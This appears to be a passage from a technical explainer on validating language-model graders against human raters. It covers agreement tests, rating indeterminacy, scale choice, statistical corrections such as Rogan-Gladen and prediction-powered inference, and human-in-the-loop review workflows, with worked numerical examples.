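Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The models date from 2024, so the pass rates are out of date, but the differences between criteria are still useful. In one dataset, raters judged the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten criteria. A developer who tested only the overall result could let a model grade a criterion it judges badly.

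The default values of ε give the largest head start to graders compared with experts, because experts cost the most. But developers often hire experts because mistakes would be serious, so someone checking a medical chatbot might reasonably want a smaller head start. Calderon and colleagues also prove that the grader that does best on the test always gives the majority's category or, for numerical scores, the average. A grader could therefore pass while missing an objection that only a minority of raters would raise.

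### Current graders beside human agreement

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, but many projects use a large pool of raters who each rate a few outputs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such projects. It randomly draws three human ratings for each output, replaces one with the grader's, and measures how much agreement changes across the whole set. It repeats this many times with different draws.

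The grader passes if the test can rule out a drop in agreement larger than a set margin. With three ratings per output, the margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement),

where agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. If people agree at 0.60, the margin is 0.04. If they agree at only 0.20, it is 0.08. Below about 0.1, the margin is so generous that even a grader answering at random sometimes passed in simulations, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

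They applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each dataset. The table shows agreement among people on six of the text datasets, and the agreement when one of two recent models replaced a person.

| Dataset | Three people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and two people | GPT-5.6 Terra and two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
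| MultiPref, choice between two answers | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| SummEval, quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| CEBaB, opinions in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Models can grade a task poorly even when human raters agree closely on it. Every model failed on the Loneliness dataset, where people agreed almost perfectly, though all of them passed on the restaurant reviews.

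With a standard prompt that asks the model to reason first, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised the figure to 47%. The higher figure probably overstates the graders' performance, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A developer who tries several prompts should use some of the human-rated outputs to choose one and the rest for the final test.

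One dataset can be used to check the test itself, because its images have known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But recognising an object in a photograph is very different from judging a consoling reply, and most rating tasks have no known correct labels.

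Earlier large comparisons also found that results depend on the task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgements, and tested 11 models on it. The models' agreement with human raters varied widely depending on the property being judged, the raters' expertise, and whether a person or a machine had written the text.

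Model graders seem to do better when a rubric breaks the judgement into specific questions. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had doctors decide whether answers met particular criteria, then compared GPT-4.1's decisions with theirs. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed criteria and false matches. It did better than the average doctor in five of the seven subject areas. These results support using GPT-4.1 to check those criteria, but not to find faults that the rubric leaves out.

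GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is a harder case because experts compare whole documents, presentations and other finished products. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that their automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If coin flips would match an expert about half the time, the grader achieved only about three-quarters of the improvement over chance that a second expert did. OpenAI offered the grader as an experimental service and did not treat it as a replacement for the experts.

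### When several scores are defensible

All these comparisons assume that a rater's single answer expresses what the rater thinks. Often a rater could defend more than one answer, but the form allows only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Unlike disagreement between raters, it can arise within one person. For example, a joke might be harmful between strangers but not between friends, and the rater doesn't know which case applies.

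Suppose 100 people judge such a joke. Forty consider only "harmful" reasonable, 30 consider only "harmless" reasonable, and 30 would accept either. If those last 30 choose "harmless" on a two-option form, the result is 60 to 40 for "harmless". Now suppose a grader is sampled many times and its judgments split in the same proportions, but it chooses "harmful" whenever it would accept either. It answers "harmful" 70% of the time. The developer would conclude that the grader disagrees with people about the joke, when it differs only in which answer it chooses if both are acceptable. A grader that interpreted the joke less accurately could match the human majority by accident.

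Adding more raters doesn't solve this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when more than one answer seems reasonable, we can't determine from their single answers which answers they considered reasonable, because infinitely many combinations would produce the same votes.

Their experiments covered 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. In one test on toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first when the researchers compared sets of reasonable answers, but seventh when they compared single answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on single answers, but was 30% worse than Mistral Small at making the filtering decisions people would make.

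Those figures depend on simulated human data, because the researchers asked the models for all reasonable answers but had only single answers from people. They varied how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, assuming that this rate fell within the range they had seen in the models. The rankings therefore show how badly the usual check could fail, but not how often it does.

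The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "depends on the context" and explain exactly when to use it. Another is to ask raters to tick every score they could defend. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that asking for both kinds of answer on just 100 items recovered most of the benefit. On a five-point scale, a psychiatrist might tick both 3 and 4 for an answer that never mentions it comes from an AI, and a grader that gives either score would then count as correct.

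The developer still has to decide how to count ambiguous outputs in a release decision. Suppose 88 of 100 outputs are clearly acceptable, four are clearly unacceptable and eight could be either. If the threshold is 95%, the model passes with 96% when the ambiguous outputs count as acceptable and fails with 88% when they don't. Counting them as acceptable may be fine for rude jokes, but a developer has good reason to count medical instructions as unacceptable if they could reasonably be read as dangerous. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the result, so that it can't pick the one that lets the model pass.

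### Choosing the scale

The range of the scale can also change how closely a model's scores match people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the students' average with the models' average using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Unlike ordinary correlation, this form of the ICC falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other. A value of 1 means the scores are identical.

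| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| STS-B, similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| ToxiGen, toxic language | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MoralChoice, moral decisions | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| SummEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MT-Bench, open-ended questions | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

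The 0–5 scale matched human ratings best overall and on four of the six sets, but only 25 items came from each set, and the overall gap between 0–5 and 0–100 could be due to chance. Li and colleagues note that the best scale can depend on the task. They also call 0–10 consistently the weakest, but exceptions in their own results include DeepSeek-V3.2, which matched human ratings least well on 0–100, and MT-Bench, where 0–10 did best.

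Raters could also give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale. The study's result about numerical ranges may therefore not apply to the usual form, where raters must choose a whole number.

Agreement between models and humans varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, it was above 0.85 for toxic language and below 0.6 for summaries and open-ended answers. The models also agreed poorly with one another on summaries and open-ended answers, although the students' averages were reliable. The overall figure of 0.85 mostly reflects the easy tasks, so it hides these differences. A developer choosing a grader for chatbot answers should look at the result for that task, then test two or three scales on its own outputs.

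### Correcting a pass rate

A grader that fails a replacement test may still be useful if the developer can measure its errors and correct for them. The Rogan-Gladen correction, from medical screening, does this for verdicts with two options. It reverses the earlier calculation of how missed faults and false alarms change a reported fault rate:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate + r − 1) / (a + r − 1).

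Here a is the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, and r is the share of bad ones that it rejects.

Suppose a grader passes 92% of a model's outputs. On outputs that people have also judged, it accepts 98% of the good ones and rejects 60% of the bad ones. The corrected pass rate is

(0.92 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.58 = 0.897.

The model's corrected score is 89.7%, just short of a 90% threshold, although the grader accepts 92% of its outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 897 are good. The grader accepts 879 of those and 41 of the 103 bad ones, for a total of 920.

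The corrected pass rate is sensitive to both error rates. If the grader rejects 70% of bad outputs, the corrected rate is 91.2% and the model passes. If only the grader's acceptance rate for good outputs changes, from 98% to 96%, the corrected rate is 92.9%. To estimate r from 50 bad outputs, people would have to judge nearly 500 random ones, since only about one in ten is bad. Even then, the 95% interval for r would run from about 46% to 72%, and the corrected pass rate from 86% to 91%. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the grader's raw pass rate and in its acceptance rate for good outputs.

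The formula's denominator is zero for a grader that accepts good and bad outputs equally often, because a + r = 1. For a grader only slightly better than that, the denominator is close to zero, so small measurement errors become large ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, simulated graders that were right 60% of the time on both good and bad items. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best alternatives.

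### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average directly and doesn't need separate error rates. The grader scores every output, people score a random sample of them, and the developer subtracts the average difference:

corrected mean = grader's mean − average of (grader's score − human score).

Suppose the grader's mean score over 10,000 outputs is 4.3. On a random sample of 200 of those outputs, people score 0.4 lower than the grader on average. The corrected mean is 3.9, so a model that seemed to clear a threshold of 4 now misses it. If the differences between human and grader scores on each output have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is about 0.11, and a true mean of 4 is still just within it.

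If the 200 human scores have a standard deviation of 1, using them alone would give a margin of 0.14, so the grader has made the estimate somewhat more precise. If the grader's scores were erratic and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin would be 0.17, and the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human scores alone.

A variant called PPI++ avoids that by deciding how much weight to give the grader:

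corrected mean = human mean on the sample + λ × (grader's mean on all outputs − grader's mean on the sample).

Suppose the human raters' mean on the sample is 3.8 and the grader's is 4.2. If λ (lambda) is 1, the estimate is 3.8 + (4.3 − 4.2) = 3.9, the same as plain PPI. If λ is 0, the estimate is the human mean, 3.8. The developer estimates the λ that gives the narrowest interval, so a poor grader gets little weight.

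For scores with several levels, the most precise method can be even more flexible. It calculates the average human score for each score the grader gives, applies those averages to all the outputs, and corrects any remaining difference on the human sample. This helps when, for example, a grader's 5 corresponds to a human 4.2 but its 2 corresponds to a human 2, a pattern that no single weight can describe exactly.

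Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 graded the same pairs of answers. The researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as known and tried to recover the win rate among all the votes, repeating this with 1,000 random samples. A 90% interval should contain that win rate 90% of the time, but in three of the six combinations of grader and rival, the interval from uncorrected grader scores never contained it.

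PPI++ and two related methods came close to 90%, with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Plain PPI's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96, out of a possible 100. Even the best intervals couldn't show which model people preferred. Each used only 41 to 49 human votes, and a simple calculation from those votes alone gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the graders seem to have saved no human labels in this test. They were poor judges of these pairs, and GPT-5.2 was not always the better grader.

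Both corrections need the human-rated outputs to be representative of the outputs the developer wants to know about. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the outputs that people rate are chosen at random. If people instead rate outputs that someone found suspicious, the difference between their scores and the grader's will be atypical, and the correction will be wrong.

The two methods give different results when the developer reuses an old correction for a new model. Suppose the grader in the pass-rate example had the same error rates on an older model, but only 80% of that model's outputs were good. The grader passed 86.4% of them, so its pass rate was 6.4 points too high. Subtracting 6.4 points from the new model's 92% gives 85.6%, which is about 4 points too low. The Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 89.7%, because it only assumes that the error rates are the same for both models.

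Those rates may not hold for the new model either, since a better model's faults can be harder to spot. Chen and colleagues leave such changes to future work. A fresh random sample of the new model's outputs is safer for a release decision.

### Corrections inherit the human bias

Both methods treat the human score as the truth. The corrected mean of 3.9 estimates what these raters would have given if they had scored all 10,000 outputs. If the raters are 0.3 points too generous, the right answer is 3.6, and collecting more grader scores won't expose the error.

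Correcting a good grader's pass rate against human labels can make it less accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. Human raters notice 60 of the faults, the grader notices the same 60 and another 30, and neither rejects a sound output. The grader's pass rate is 91%, close to the true 90%. But the human raters passed the other 30 faulty outputs, so the grader's rejections of them count as errors. The Rogan-Gladen formula therefore adjusts the pass rate to 94%, the same rate the human raters would have reported.

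The replacement tests have the same weakness. Omar and colleagues say that every test relying on human ratings is limited by any bias that people and the grader share. Their test also draws on the whole pool of raters, so in simulations a grader that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, whatever the smaller group thought. If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can run the test within each group, provided at least three members of that group have rated every output.

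Experts who re-examined the cases where people and the grader disagree would find the 30 faults in the example, but not the ten that both missed. Finding those takes planted errors, or a random sample that experts examine with much more time than ordinary raters get.

### How many human labels a grader can save

The corrections need some human labels, and developers hope that a good grader will let them use only a few. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than half.

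The variance formula for PPI++ helps explain why. If the developer can get any number of grader scores for free, it needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as it would without a grader, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the developer would need 1,000 human labels to measure this precisely enough without a grader.

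| Grader | Share of verdicts that are right | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 90% | 1,000 |
| Is right about 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones | 90% | 610 |
| Rejects every wrong answer and one in nine correct ones | 90% | 556 |
| Is right about 97% of correct answers and 97% of wrong ones | 97% | 268 |

The first three graders are exactly as accurate as the model. The first saves no human ratings because its verdicts never vary. The third saves less than half of them, even though its errors are arranged as helpfully as that accuracy allows. When a model is nearly always right, a grader's few mistakes are about as numerous as the model errors it is meant to catch.

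Developers most want to save labels on their newest model, and the limit applies there because that model may well be better than any available grader. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical maximum.

However, a grader may be more accurate at checking answers than the model is at producing them, especially if it has an expert's reference answer or can run a program. The limit then does not apply, and the savings can be large, as in the last row of the table. But writing a reference answer also takes an expert's time, which the developer should count before claiming a saving.

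### Who scores first

A developer that uses both people and a model grader can have people score each output before they see the grader's score, with a second reviewer settling large disagreements. This human-first workflow costs the most, but it keeps the human scores independent, so the developer can use them to validate or correct the grader.

In a grader-first workflow, the reviewer sees the machine's score and confirms or changes it. That score can act as an anchor, pulling the reviewer's judgement towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people who made more than 7,000 judgements on subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model made people more confident but not faster. People followed the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed, and language models appeared to perform better when they were evaluated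 against those labels.

The last result is the most serious for validation. Suppose a grader and an independent reviewer would agree on 70% of outputs. If the reviewer sees the grader's scores and adopts them in 40% of the remaining cases, agreement rises to 82%. The developer might then approve the grader because of agreement that came from showing its scores to the reviewer.

Some of those changes may be improvements, because a grader can point out an error the reviewer missed. The developer can test this by hiding the score from a random half of the reviewers and having experts check a sample of each half's reviews. If the reviewers who saw the score catch more real faults, showing it is useful for everyday quality control. The labels used to validate the grader should still come from people who haven't seen its score.

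The third workflow, escalation, has the grader score everything and sends only the hard cases to people. A case might count as hard if its score is close to the threshold, two graders disagree, or the subject is dangerous. People can then spend their time on the outputs that seem to need it. But this workflow can miss confident mistakes, because a grader that is wrong about a drug interaction may give the answer a clear 5, and nobody will look at it.

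The developer can guard against this by having people also rate a random sample of the cases that weren't escalated. Suppose the grader escalates 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people find that 200 of them are bad. People also check a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find six bad ones, or 2%, which suggests about 180 among all 9,000. The estimated total is 380 bad outputs, or 3.8%, so about 96.2% are acceptable and the model misses a 97% threshold.

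The correct calculation counts each verdict from the second group 30 times as much as one from the first, because it represents 30 outputs. If the developer had counted only the escalated cases, it would have reported 200 bad outputs, or 2%, and passed the model. Pooling all 1,300 human verdicts as though they were one random sample would have produced a rate of nearly 16%.

Even the correct estimate is uncertain. Six bad outputs out of 300 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.9% and 4.3%, so the overall rate could be from 2.8% to 5.9%, and the model might just meet the threshold. To settle the question, the developer should have people check more of the outputs that the grader was sure about, because people have already checked the escalated ones.
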